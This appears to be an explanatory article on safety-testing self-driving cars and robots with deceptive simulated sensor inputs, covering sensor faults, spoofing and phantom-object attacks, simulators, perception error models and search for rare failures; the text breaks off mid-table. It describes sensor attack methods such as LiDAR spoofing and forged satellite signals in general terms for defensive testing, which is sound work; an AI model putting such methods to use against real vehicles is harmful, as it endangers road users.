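# Testing Autonomous Systems with Deceptive Simulated Inputs

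## How autonomous systems can be misled through their sensors

Self-driving cars, drones and robots act on data from their sensors, and false data can lead them to act wrongly. A car may brake for a nonexistent obstacle or hit a real one. Engineers look for such mistakes in advance by running the vehicle, aircraft, robot or software, called the system under test, in a simulator. They feed it data that misrepresent the simulated world and watch what it decides to do. These misleading data, called the deceptive input, may imitate a broken sensor, a deliberate attack or a scene that is hard to interpret.

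The system's decision matters most, because many sensor errors do no harm. For example, a car's software might label a shadow on the far pavement as a pedestrian but still drive correctly. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, and argued that a corrupted measurement matters only if it survives later processing and changes how the vehicle moves.

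### One cycle of a self-driving car

A car driving down a city street towards a stopped van uses its sensors to collect raw data such as images, laser echoes, radio echoes and a satellite position. Perception software turns these data into a description of the surroundings called the perceived state, usually a list of objects with positions and speeds. The van might appear as a vehicle 40 metres ahead with a speed of zero. Perception also works out where the car itself is. The planner uses the perceived state, the map and the route to choose what to do, such as slowing down and moving into the next lane. Control then converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, the sensors take new readings and the process repeats.

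Between perceiving and planning, most self-driving cars also track objects and predict their movement, and both steps can make a false detection worse. Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that the system treats a van as the same object over time. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who uses a laser to create a phantom, an object that the system perceives but that does not exist. A phantom car less than five metres ahead would trigger hard braking at once, but current equipment can hardly create one that close against a modern sensor. A moving phantom at medium range is easier to produce. Tracking retains the phantom through frames in which it is not detected, prediction extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

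Drones and ground robots go through the same stages with a different emphasis. A drone must first keep itself level. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, runs its stabilising controllers on motion readings about 400 times a second, so a false motion reading can affect the motors within milliseconds.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light but not distance, which software has to estimate from geometry. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of camera, LiDAR and radar faults, describes how lenses crack, pixels die, and low sun or a raindrop can hide part of the scene. An attacker can also put something in front of the camera, such as a printed patch or a projected image.

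LiDAR sends out laser light and, in most designs, times the echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An ageing laser shortens the sensor's range, fog scatters the beam, and very absorbent surfaces return no echo. Attackers can fire carefully timed pulses that pass for echoes, adding false points or masking real ones.

Radar uses millimetre radio waves to measure an object's distance, speed and direction. It works in the dark and copes well with bad weather. Its characteristic error is the ghost target, which appears when a signal bounces off a reflective surface on its way back. A radar knocked slightly out of alignment will also report real objects in the wrong place.

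A satellite positioning receiver computes its position and the time from satellite signals. Tall buildings block or reflect those signals, and a transmitter on the ground can send forged ones.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rate of turn. The system adds up these readings to track its motion between position fixes, so even a small constant error in them makes its estimated position drift further from the truth until it is corrected. Sound or electromagnetic interference can disturb the readings.

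Engineers combine data from several sensors into one perceived state, a practice called sensor fusion, partly because different sensors fail in different conditions. Fog, for example, degrades cameras and LiDAR but leaves radar mostly unaffected. But if the software gives most weight to the LiDAR, a phantom in the LiDAR data can end up in the perceived state regardless of what the camera shows. Possenti and colleagues add that fusion can hide a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault.

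### Faults, attacks and confusing scenes

Deceptive inputs come in three kinds, and the car industry has a separate standard for each. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists ISO 26262 for faults, ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a system works as built but not well enough.

An imitated fault reproduces the output of a broken or degraded sensor. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. A tester might freeze the camera on one frame, let the satellite position drift by a few centimetres a second, or delete a sector of the LiDAR's view. The fault may be permanent or intermittent.

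A simulated attack copies what a hostile person could do. The main technique is spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a fake signal that it accepts as real.

A confusing scene can mislead an autonomous system without a sensor fault or an attack. For example, a van may carry a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors, or a billboard may show a stop sign. The camera records the light correctly, but the perception software misinterprets the scene. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insect that landed on a rear camera, causing the software that stitches the images into an all-round view to display a giant fly blocking the surroundings.

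The three categories overlap. A sticker on a stop sign is an attack if someone designed it to fool cars but a confusing scene if a teenager put it there for fun, even though the camera records the same image. Terminology also varies. Possenti and colleagues call fog and rain "faults" but note that the standards place them under ISO 21448.

This overlap also allows one test method to serve all three. The planner receives only the perceived state, and as Nascimento and colleagues point out, very different disturbances can all make that state contain a false object, miss a real one or put an object in the wrong place. A phantom pedestrian could come from a stray radar reflection, a spoofing laser or a poster at a bus stop. In each case, the tester can add the phantom to the simulation and see whether the car brakes, swerves or carries on. The tester must still choose the timing carefully, because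 an attacker can pick the worst possible moment and keep the deception going, whereas errors from a loose connector occur at arbitrary times.

How likely each deception is in real life is another matter, and here the three kinds need separate treatment.

For faults, engineers have failure rates. White, in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, gives the basic rule. If components 1 to *n* fail at constant rates λ₁ to λₙ, then the probability that a given failure lies in component *j* is

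λⱼ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ).

White describes a hypothetical flight computer with seven processors and forty-two data links. On average, each processor fails permanently once in a million hours, and each link once in 100,000 hours. At these rates, about 98% of permanent failures occur in the links, so a realistic test programme should put most of its artificial faults there.

Confusing scenes have no failure rate because no component breaks. Their frequency depends on where and when the vehicle drives; a car that stays on desert highways, for example, will encounter few photographs of cyclists. ISO 26262 has a rating for this, called exposure, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists with severity and controllability as the components of risk. But exposure is hard to estimate for a scene nobody has thought of, and ISO 21448 has to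 deal with unknown scenes as well as known ones. Replacing a camera that isn't broken will not help a system that misreads a scene, and according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 rejects treating such weaknesses as equivalent to faults because they call for different measures.

An attacker chooses whether and when to strike, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore rates attacks by feasibility, on four levels from very low to high. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes one common way to do this, which adds up scores for the time needed, the expertise, the knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity and the equipment. When several routes lead to the same result, the standard's example is to use the score of the most feasible one, presumably because a sensible attacker would take it. For faults, by contrast,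 the rates of independent causes are added together.

### Modular systems and end-to-end models

The cycle above describes a modular system, which has separate parts for perception, planning and control. An end-to-end system replaces these parts with one learned model that turns sensor data directly into a path or an action. Some recent end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), build on a language model and can also explain their actions in words.

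A system's design determines where a tester can insert false data. In a modular system, the perception module passes a list of objects to the planner, and a tester can add a phantom object or delete a real car from that list without changing the sensor data. A pure end-to-end model has no such list, so the tester has to create a convincing false image or point cloud. If the car then behaves oddly, it is much harder to tell whether the error was in perception or in planning.

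Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test driving systems. Eighty worked on modular systems and twenty on end-to-end ones. Most came from research institutes, so the split is a weak guide to which systems are on the road. None of those testing end-to-end models used methods that require full access to the system's internals, but half reported using methods that need partial access. Liao and colleagues suggest that this may include inspecting signals at intermediate layers of the network, though they did not establish what these testers did. Researchers in the survey tended to regard end-to-end systems as simpler because they have fewer parts to connect. People who had to deploy them often disagreed, because a network that nobody can interpret is hard to debug and certify.

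### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, nothing the system does can change the input it receives. For example, a tester might add a phantom car to a recording of a real drive and play it to the system. If the system commands hard braking, the street in the recording still moves past at the original speed. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions affect what it senses next. When it brakes, its simulated car slows down, the view changes, and the car behind may or may not stop in time.

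Open-loop tests need few resources, are easy to reproduce, and show whether an input changes the system's output, but they don't show how that change affects what happens next. If perception loses a real pedestrian for half a second, an open-loop test records the wrong output, but only a closed-loop test can show whether the car still stops. Errors can also build on each other. If a false position makes the car steer slightly to the left, its cameras get an unfamiliar view of the lane, which may cause a second error that recordings of normal driving would not reveal.

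Software testers often call the two kinds offline and online testing. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 55% of respondents had done offline testing, 74% had done online testing, and many had done both.

### Why engineers test in simulation

Simulation avoids much of the danger and cost of road testing. Checking on a public road whether a car brakes for a pedestrian its sensors have stopped detecting would put people at risk. Liao and colleagues found that 62% of academic researchers used simulators, while 53% of industry practitioners concentrated on real-world testing. They attribute the researchers' preference to the expense and risk of real roads.

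Waiting for rare failures to occur is impractical. White considers the goal that a flight control system have less than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating this through flight tests with a matching level of confidence would require 1,000 aircraft to fly continuously for 21,000 years.

A simulator also lets a tester repeat a run exactly, with and without the deception, so any difference in behaviour must come from the deception. It holds a complete list of the objects it has drawn, so the tester can tell when the system has detected a phantom, an object that isn't there. On a real road, checking this takes human labelling or a second, better set of sensors, which have errors of their own. These advantages depend on the simulator being accurate enough, which testers can't take for granted.

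### Origins in fault injection

Testing with deceptive simulated inputs grew out of fault injection, the practice of deliberately introducing a fault or false value to see how a system responds. Computer engineers turned to fault injection because real failures are hard to study. A crash destroys evidence, and the original fault may have occurred long before. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes the methods in use by 1997, which included forcing voltages onto a chip's pins, bombarding the chip with heavy ions and overwriting its memory through software. A standard example is the stuck-at fault, which holds a point in a circuit at a fixed value. A frozen camera frame does much the same to a whole image.

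Aerospace engineers were early users of fault injection. In *Development and evaluation of a Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP) computer*, Lala and Smith (1983) injected 21,055 faults at the pins of a computer that NASA was evaluating. The computer detected 17,418 of them. Lala and Smith estimated that at least 80% of the undetected faults were on unused pins, where a wrong signal had no effect.

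Those unused pins illustrate a distinction from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) that most later work has adopted. A fault is the cause of an error, and an error is a wrong part of the system's internal state. A failure happens when the error reaches the outside and the system delivers incorrect service. The failure of one component is an external fault for the next, so the chain repeats. In a car, a cracked joint inside the LiDAR (a fault) corrupts a stored distance (an error), and the LiDAR outputs bad points (a failure of the LiDAR). Those bad points are an external fault for perception, which may then leave the van off its list, and the incomplete list is an external fault for the planner. The paper includes hostile acts in the same scheme by defining an attack as a malicious external fault.

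Many errors never become failures. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons, which also apply to cars. The system may have redundancy, as when radar still detects a van that the LiDAR has lost. Or the system may never need the wrong information, as when a phantom car appears on a side street that is not on the planned route. An external fault usually does harm only if the system already has an internal weakness, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. Testing with deceptive inputs is largely a search for such vulnerabilities.

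Hsueh and colleagues warn that fault injection can only study the faults that someone has chosen to imitate, and that it does not yield measures such as the mean time between failures. For example, engineers can use it to see whether a frozen camera makes a simulated car crash, but they need other data to learn how often cameras freeze.

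## Inserting false data into a simulation

A tester can insert false data at four points: the simulated scene, the raw sensor signal, the perceived state or the computing hardware. For example, to make a car overlook a van stopped 40 metres ahead, the tester can fill the simulated street with fog, erase the van's points from the LiDAR data, delete the van from the list of objects that perception sends to the planner, or corrupt the computer that runs the perception software. Whether fog hides the van depends on the sensors and the software. Deleting the van from the list always hides it, but then the test shows only how the planner responds and doesn't test perception.

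### Changing the simulated scene

The tester can change the virtual world without changing the sensors or software. They might park a van with a cyclist's photograph on its doors, lower the sun until it shines into the camera, or add a misleading road sign. The simulator computes what each sensor would record, and the system under test receives those recordings as if they came from real sensors. All of the system's software runs, so the test covers perception as well as planning. The loss of realism depends on how the simulator produces the recordings.

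Many simulators use a video game engine. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, runs on Unreal Engine. Artists build three-dimensional models of streets, vehicles and people, and the engine draws them from the position of each simulated camera. The tester can put any object anywhere. Other traffic can also react to the car being tested, as it does in Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA-based driving tests that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies as fully closed-loop.

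Game-engine images differ from real ones, and *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that perception software trained on either kind transfers poorly to the other. A car that misreads a CARLA billboard may therefore be reacting to the rendering style as much as to the billboard. The sensor models can also be inconsistent with each other. CARLA's weather settings change the camera images but not the LiDAR points, so a tester who wants fog to weaken the LiDAR has to set that separately.

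### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

A reconstruction simulator starts from the sensor recordings of a real drive. The usual technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until images drawn from the original camera positions match the recorded ones. It can then draw the street from positions the car never occupied.

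AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, lets a driving system steer through such scenes. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), at each step AlpaSim moves its virtual cameras to wherever the system has taken the car and renders new images, while a separate map and ground surface let it check for collisions and lane departures. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, describes a public AlpaSim competition that the group runs with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab. It tests entrants on thousands of unseen scenes from ten countries, and each system should produce a new plan ten times a second. *Lao Siji* (2026), a November study of the driving software openpilot, ran closed-loop tests in AlpaSim and two other reconstruction simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey.

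Some benchmarks built on recorded drives are less interactive. In the first version of NAVSIM, the system plans once from recorded observations, and the simulator follows that plan for a few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore classifies this version as open-loop.

Images reconstructed from a recording look much more like real footage than a game engine's do, but the recording limits what can happen in them. In the competition track that *Lao Siji* used, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the system brakes hard for a phantom, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and may hit the system's car. A rear-end collision is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in real traffic, where the driver behind might brake.

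Image quality also falls when the car leaves the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists blur, ghosting, missing regions and floating shapes among the results. This complicates deceptive testing because a successful deception often makes the car swerve into a region where the simulator draws the street badly, and those errors become a second, unplanned deception. In its closed-loop comparison, NVIDIA counted a collision or a departure from the road only if the car was within four metres of the recorded path.

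### Scenes generated by learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network, trained on a large amount of driving video, that generates new frames to a given specification. NVIDIA's OmniDreams, from June 2026, takes a first image, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a simple map that shows other road users as boxes. It generates the next frames from these inputs, its own earlier frames and the car's latest action. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* presents world models as a complement to reconstruction, with reconstruction supplying real places and world models varying the weather, lighting and rare events.

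*X-World 1.6* (2026), a November report from the carmaker XPeng, describes a model that generates video for seven cameras at once. Users can set the position and colour of each traffic light and the markings on the road, and can anchor the scene to a real location with a point cloud, a Gaussian reconstruction or reference photographs. A tester could show a car the same street with contradictory lights, or with lane arrows that point into oncoming traffic.

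Objects that are not on the map are harder to insert. When NVIDIA's engineers painted an unusual object into the first image, the later frames often showed visual artefacts because the image did not match the map. They trained another version of OmniDreams on maps from which they had randomly removed the boxes that mark moving road users. This version keeps an inserted animal or oversized object in view and gives it plausible motion. But the simulator still has no record of where the object is, which presumably makes it hard to tell whether the car hit it.

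World models also restrict how quickly a car can respond. The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video, and AlpaSim has to fix the car's path for that whole period in advance. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres before it can act on anything new. Generating the video also takes a lot of computing power. One of NVIDIA's GB300 processors generates four-camera video at 12 frames a second, and the company needed 16 of them to reach 105 frames a second. Quality also declines during a run. On a standard measure of the gap between generated and real video, where lower is better, the single-camera version scored 95.5 over the first five seconds of a twenty-second run and 268.4 over the last five.

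NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with its own reconstruction software, NuRec, on 501 scenes. Four driving systems ranked in the same order in both simulators, based on collisions and departures from the road. That is encouraging, but three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The test used ordinary driving, with no attempt to deceive the car.

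XPeng excluded video with flicker, overexposure, or a dirty or obstructed lens from its training data, and NVIDIA removed sequences with unreliable sensor data or visible camera artefacts from its own. Their models were therefore trained on little footage from faulty cameras. A tester who wants to simulate a cracked lens will probably have to generate a clean image and add the cracks afterwards.

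### Altering the raw signal

The second way to insert false data is to corrupt the sensor's output after the simulator has produced it. The virtual world is unchanged, but the system under test receives altered pixels, LiDAR points, timestamps or position fixes. Most basic errors have simple formulas. In the table below, *x*(*t*) is the correct reading at time *t*, and *z*(*t*) is the reading the system receives.

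| Error | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | *z*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *n*(*t*), where *n* is random with an average of zero | A grainy image at night |
| Bias | *z*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *b* | A radar that reads every distance half a metre too long |
| Drift | *z*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *rt* | A position fix that slides sideways at a steady rate *r* |
| Delay | *z*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *d*) | An image that arrives *d* seconds late |
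| Dropout | With probability *p*, *z*(*t*) is missing or repeats the last reading | A loose camera cable |

Even a slow sideways drift in a car's satellite position fix can put the car across a lane line if nothing corrects it. At five centimetres a second, the error reaches a metre after twenty seconds.

Fog needs a formula that takes distance into account. If *J* is a pixel's colour in clear air, *A* is the colour of the fog, *d* is the distance to the object and *β* is the fog's density, the camera records

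*I* = *J*e^(−*βd*) + *A*(1 − e^(−*βd*)).

In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, *β* is roughly 0.03 per metre. The colour of the van 40 metres ahead is then about 30% van and 70% fog. LiDAR light travels to the van and back, so its echo is multiplied by e^(−2*βd*), which leaves about 9% of its normal strength if the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light. Both calculations are easy because the simulator has the distance to every point in the scene.

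Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built more detailed fault models for cameras and LiDAR. Their 16 camera models include seven for damage to the camera itself, such as a lens broken by flying gravel, and nine for interference from its surroundings, such as mist on the lens. For raindrops, the software draws randomly placed, tilted streaks over the image. Pixels outside the streaks keep their original value *I*. Pixels under a streak become

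*tI* + (1 − *t*)*N*,

where *t* is the streak's transparency and *N* is random noise that stands in for refraction. A streak with a transparency of 0.6 lets through 60% of the original brightness.

In CARLA, a tester can make such changes in a callback, a short function that runs whenever a sensor has new data. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) gives several examples. The researchers turned 80% of the camera's pixels black or white at random, shifted the distances in five square patches of a depth image, and added five clusters of 100 LiDAR points between 5 and 15 metres ahead of the car. To fake the car's satellite position, they kept a true and a false record of its location and later compared them.

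That study also shows that an injection can have no effect on the system being tested. The driving model used only the camera and the depth image, so the phantom LiDAR points could not affect its decisions. The researchers also simulated an attack that limited sensors to 20 updates a second, but they collected sensor data only 10 times a second, so the limit probably removed nothing.

AlpaSim makes this kind of alteration fairly easy to add. It runs the image renderer, the driving system and the physics as separate programs that exchange messages. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* describes a new plugin system for these programs. A tester could put a program between the renderer and the driving system to smear, delay or drop images.

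The hardest part of altering raw signals is keeping them consistent. A van blocks LiDAR beams, so the road behind it produces no echoes. If a tester deletes the van's points, a van-shaped gap remains in the data, which a real failure might not leave. When adding a phantom object, the tester has to remove the points behind it, because a solid object would hide them. Altering only the LiDAR data leaves the camera and radar data unchanged, so sensor fusion may reject the alteration. That can be a fair test of a laser attack, but it is a poor simulation of heavy rain, which would also affect the camera.

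### Changing the perceived state

The third way to insert false data, which works only in modular systems, is to edit the object list before it reaches the planner. The tester can delete a car, add a phantom object, move a pedestrian two metres to the left, or supply a list that is half a second old.

Inserting false data into a simulation takes little computation, because the simulator does not have to draw any images, and it lets the tester choose exactly which error occurs. But perception does not run, so the simulation cannot show whether a real system would ever make that error. For example, a tester might delete a pedestrian five metres away in clear daylight, an error that a real system may almost never make.

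### Perception error models

Perception error models address this problem by drawing their errors from the record of a real detector. Piazzoni and colleagues introduced the idea in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), partly because realistic sensor simulation took too much computing power to run in real time. If *W* is the true set of objects and *E* is the error, the planner receives

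*W̃* = *W* + *E*,

and its response depends on *W̃*. The model takes the true objects from the simulator and supplies a plausible *E*.

For the 2023 version, Piazzoni and colleagues estimated *E* from real data. They ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset that gives the true positions of the objects around the car. They then matched each real object to Apollo's detection of it, allowing the two positions to differ by up to ten metres. Since detectors do worse with distant or partly hidden objects, the researchers divided the area around the car into zones of 30 degrees by 10 metres, with four levels of visibility in each. They made a separate error model for each combination of zone and visibility, using data from neighbouring combinations where there was too little.

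In the simulator, the model handles each real object in two steps. It first determines whether the car detects the object, using a Markov chain in which the probability of detection depends on whether the car detected the object a moment earlier. If the car detects the object, the model draws an error in the object's distance and direction from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). *CoPEM* (2022) uses the same two steps for cooperative perception.

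The Markov chain matters because real detectors tend to lose an object for several frames in a row. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian in 90% of frames. If detection in each frame were independent of the others, the average gap would last 1.1 frames, and the tracker could easily fill it in. Now suppose a detected pedestrian stays detected in the next frame with probability 0.98, and a missed one stays missed with probability 0.82. The car still detects the pedestrian in 90% of frames, but the average gap lasts 5.6 frames, or more than half a second at ten frames a second.

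Piazzoni and colleagues used their models to compare three sets of sensors: a camera alone, LiDAR alone, and a combination of camera, LiDAR and radar. They connected each model to Apollo's planner and ran every test 500 times. In one test, a pedestrian stepped into the road. With camera errors, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With errors from LiDAR or the combined sensors, it never came that close. Comparing detection rates alone would not have revealed this difference, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others. But it put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so the planner didn't predict a collision.

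Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot produce phantoms. The software goes through the real objects one by one and removes or shifts each one, so it cannot add an object that isn't there. To add phantoms, the researchers would need a separate model of how often they appear, where, and for how long. Simulated sensor data avoid this limitation because the real perception software runs and makes its own false detections. But Piazzoni and colleagues point out that someone still has to check whether those false detections are realistic, which again requires knowing how often the real system makes them.

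### Six perception errors at one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues defined six types of error, including phantoms, rather than fitting errors to a detector. They call these errors hallucinations and measured how much harm each type did.

A simulated car has to cross a one-way street at an intersection without traffic lights. Five other vehicles with right of way approach from the left, accelerating from rest to speeds of up to 54 km/h. The car's simple planner predicts when the intersection will be empty, picks the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the throttle and brakes to arrive in time. A separate program changes the perceived state before the planner receives it.

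Nascimento and colleagues tested 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and duration, with about 50 runs of each. After discarding invalid runs, they had 9,661 runs with the injection program on and 8,695 baseline runs with it off. The baseline runs also included ordinary sensor uncertainty, so they didn't represent perfect perception.

The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the baseline, and the average reduction in the shortest distance between the car and another vehicle.

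| Error | What the planner receives | Odds of collision | Reduction in shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A list without one of the first three crossing cars | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | No cars in a sector 40°, 50° or 60° wide | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
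| Latency | Positions 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | Distances multiplied by a random factor | 1.46 times (not significant) | 1.52 m |

Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times higher with the program on. Only about one in a hundred baseline runs ended in a collision, so a fivefold increase means roughly five in a hundred.

The effect of each error depended heavily on its details. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while none of the leftward rotations had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Removing or inventing the first car in the queue multiplied the odds by 6.09, whereas removing or inventing the third reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout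 and timing of this one intersection and warn against applying the figures elsewhere.

In linear drift, the planner receives a false distance *d*′ = *d*(1 + *u*), where *d* is a crossing car's true distance from the intersection. The program picks *u* at random between −1 and 1 at the start of each run and applies it to every car. This error reduced the shortest distance by 1.52 metres without a significant rise in collisions. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the result as hidden risk because the safety margin shrinks, but not by enough to cause crashes in this scenario. Another possible reason collisions did not rise significantly is that the error is proportional to distance, so it disappears as a car reaches the intersection, where a collision would happen.

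The collision result for linear drift is also imprecise. Linear drift had only one setting and so only about 500 runs, compared with about 4,000 for angular drift. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 2.74 times the baseline odds, so the result does not rule out a substantial increase.

The distance figures have a more serious problem. In half of the 200 combinations, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur. The probability was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs contained an error. Even if the shortest distance had been zero in every run with an error, the group's average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres from the baseline of 8.62, but Nascimento and colleagues report a fall of 1.73 metres. Something other than the errors probably differed between these runs and the baseline runs, perhaps the extra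 processing time of the injection program. Much of the 1.52-metre reduction for linear drift could have the same cause.

The collision figures look more reliable. At probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds of a collision were no higher than in the baseline, so switching on the program did not by itself cause crashes. At 50%, the odds were 8.53 times higher. But the odds in the table are averages over all five probabilities and include many runs without errors, so they understate the danger of an error that does occur. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors occurred.

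### Faults in the computing hardware

Finally, testers can insert false data into the computer that runs the driving software. A stray particle or a failing chip can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1, and the wrong value passes into later calculations. Testers often study these errors with a hardware-in-the-loop rig, in which the driving software runs on the kind of computer used in a real vehicle while a second computer simulates the world.

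In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) connected a workstation running CARLA to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The workstation sends camera images ten times a second, and the Jetson returns driving commands a hundred times a second. They used software to flip bits in the Jetson's processors. In a modular system, flips in the control software did the most harm and flips in perception did the least. Yuan and Kurdahi explain that control errors act directly on the vehicle, while a perception error must first pass through the planner, and a new image arrives a tenth of a second later.

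Because the rig runs on real hardware, it also captures timing problems that an ordinary simulation can miss. Yuan and Kurdahi delayed the timestamps on camera images, and the system discarded any that arrived too late. The modular system completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres when it lost 1% of its frames, but only 55% when it lost 10%. Lost frames had much less effect on following another vehicle, where success fell from nearly 100% to 94%.

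The same rig can imitate a camera that has been knocked out of alignment. Yuan and Kurdahi changed the stored record of where each camera points, without moving the cameras. In a real accident, the camera would move and the record would stay the same, but either mismatch makes the software misjudge where objects are.

Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write CARLA scenarios that reproduce the effects of a given fault. They estimate that this cuts the time needed to prepare tests for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes.

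### When one fault affects several sensors

An advantage of changing the perceived state is that the same test works with any combination of sensors and detectors, provided that the system has an object list to change. An altered camera image, by contrast, is useful only for a system with a similar camera. Nascimento and colleagues could apply their six errors to a car that uses only cameras and to one that also has LiDAR, and compare the results directly.

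A real fault usually causes several errors at once. Tian and colleagues give bumpy roads as a cause of both tilted cameras and displaced LiDAR units, so a single pothole could disturb both. Rain that streaks the camera lens also weakens LiDAR echoes, and an overloaded processor can delay everything at once. If a tester only deletes a van from the object list, the car still receives correct data about lane markings, traffic lights and its own position. In fog, several of these could be wrong together.

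This can make a test too easy, because the planner still has good information about everything except the van. It can also make a test too hard, because it leaves out the warning signs of real fog, such as falling detection confidence, which might lead a well-designed car to slow down before it loses the van. Aircraft testing has the same problem. Boeing's early simulator tests of the 737 MAX reproduced an unwanted nose-down movement but not the alarms that the faulty sensor causing it would also have set off.

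Testers can change several things in the object list at once, but they need to know which errors occur together. Fitted perception error models do not yet fully capture this. Piazzoni and colleagues' model draws the errors for each object separately, so if it misses each of two pedestrians 10% of the time, it will miss both only about 1% of the time. In thick fog or with a blocked lens, a real car that misses one pedestrian is likely to miss the other too. To find out how often that happens, testers have to put the fog in the scene or the dirt on the lens and run the real perception software.

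## Searching for the inputs that cause failure

A tester who can hide a stopped van from a car's planner still has to decide when to hide it and for how long. Most choices do no harm. For example, if the van disappears for half a second while it is 200 metres away, the car can still brake in time. A good driving system passes nearly all randomly chosen tests, so testers use search software that uses the result of each run to choose the next.

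### Why random trials rarely find rare failures

Random testing finds failures in a weak system but becomes less useful as the system improves. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a highway simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added random errors to that vehicle's perceived position. In 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the other vehicle. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic, crashed in 40.1% of its random runs.

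If a fraction *P* of runs end in failure, a tester needs 1/*P* runs on average to see one failure, and many more to measure *P*. For rare failures, the relative error in the estimate of *P* after *N* runs is about 1/√(*NP*), so an error of 10% requires 100/*P* runs. When *P* is one in 100,000, that is ten million runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare-event estimation, gives the same figure. Running them one after another at the speed of the truck simulation would take about 15 years.

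Failures are rare partly because the right error must occur at the right moment and last long enough. Even if the only possible error is missing one object, ten seconds of driving at ten frames a second allow 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns of detections and misses.

### Safety margin functions

A pass-or-fail result can't guide a search towards failure, because a car that stops a centimetre short of a van gets the same result as one that stops ten metres short. A safety margin function gives each run a number that falls below zero when the car breaks a safety rule. The search can then look for inputs that lower the number.

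A common choice of margin is the closest distance between the car and anything else, minus the smallest distance allowed. For more complicated rules, engineers often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* how such a rule yields a margin, called its robustness. Suppose the car must always stay at least 1 metre from the obstacle ahead and within 0.8 metres of the lane's centre. At each moment, the software subtracts 1 from the distance and subtracts the sideways offset from 0.8. The margin for the run is the lowest value either result reaches.

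In this example, the lane number can never exceed 0.8, so it alone sets the margin until the car is within 1.8 metres of the obstacle. Until then, the margin gives the search no information about an approaching crash. Corso and colleagues describe such differences in scale as a known difficulty. Testers can rescale each quantity, but they need to know its range first.

### Three tasks and a worked example

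Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. In the table, *x* is a sequence of deceptive inputs, *p*(*x*) is its probability and *m*(*x*) is the safety margin of the resulting run.

| Task | What the search looks for |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Any *x* with *m*(*x*) < 0 |
| Most likely failure | The *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) among those with *m*(*x*) < 0 |
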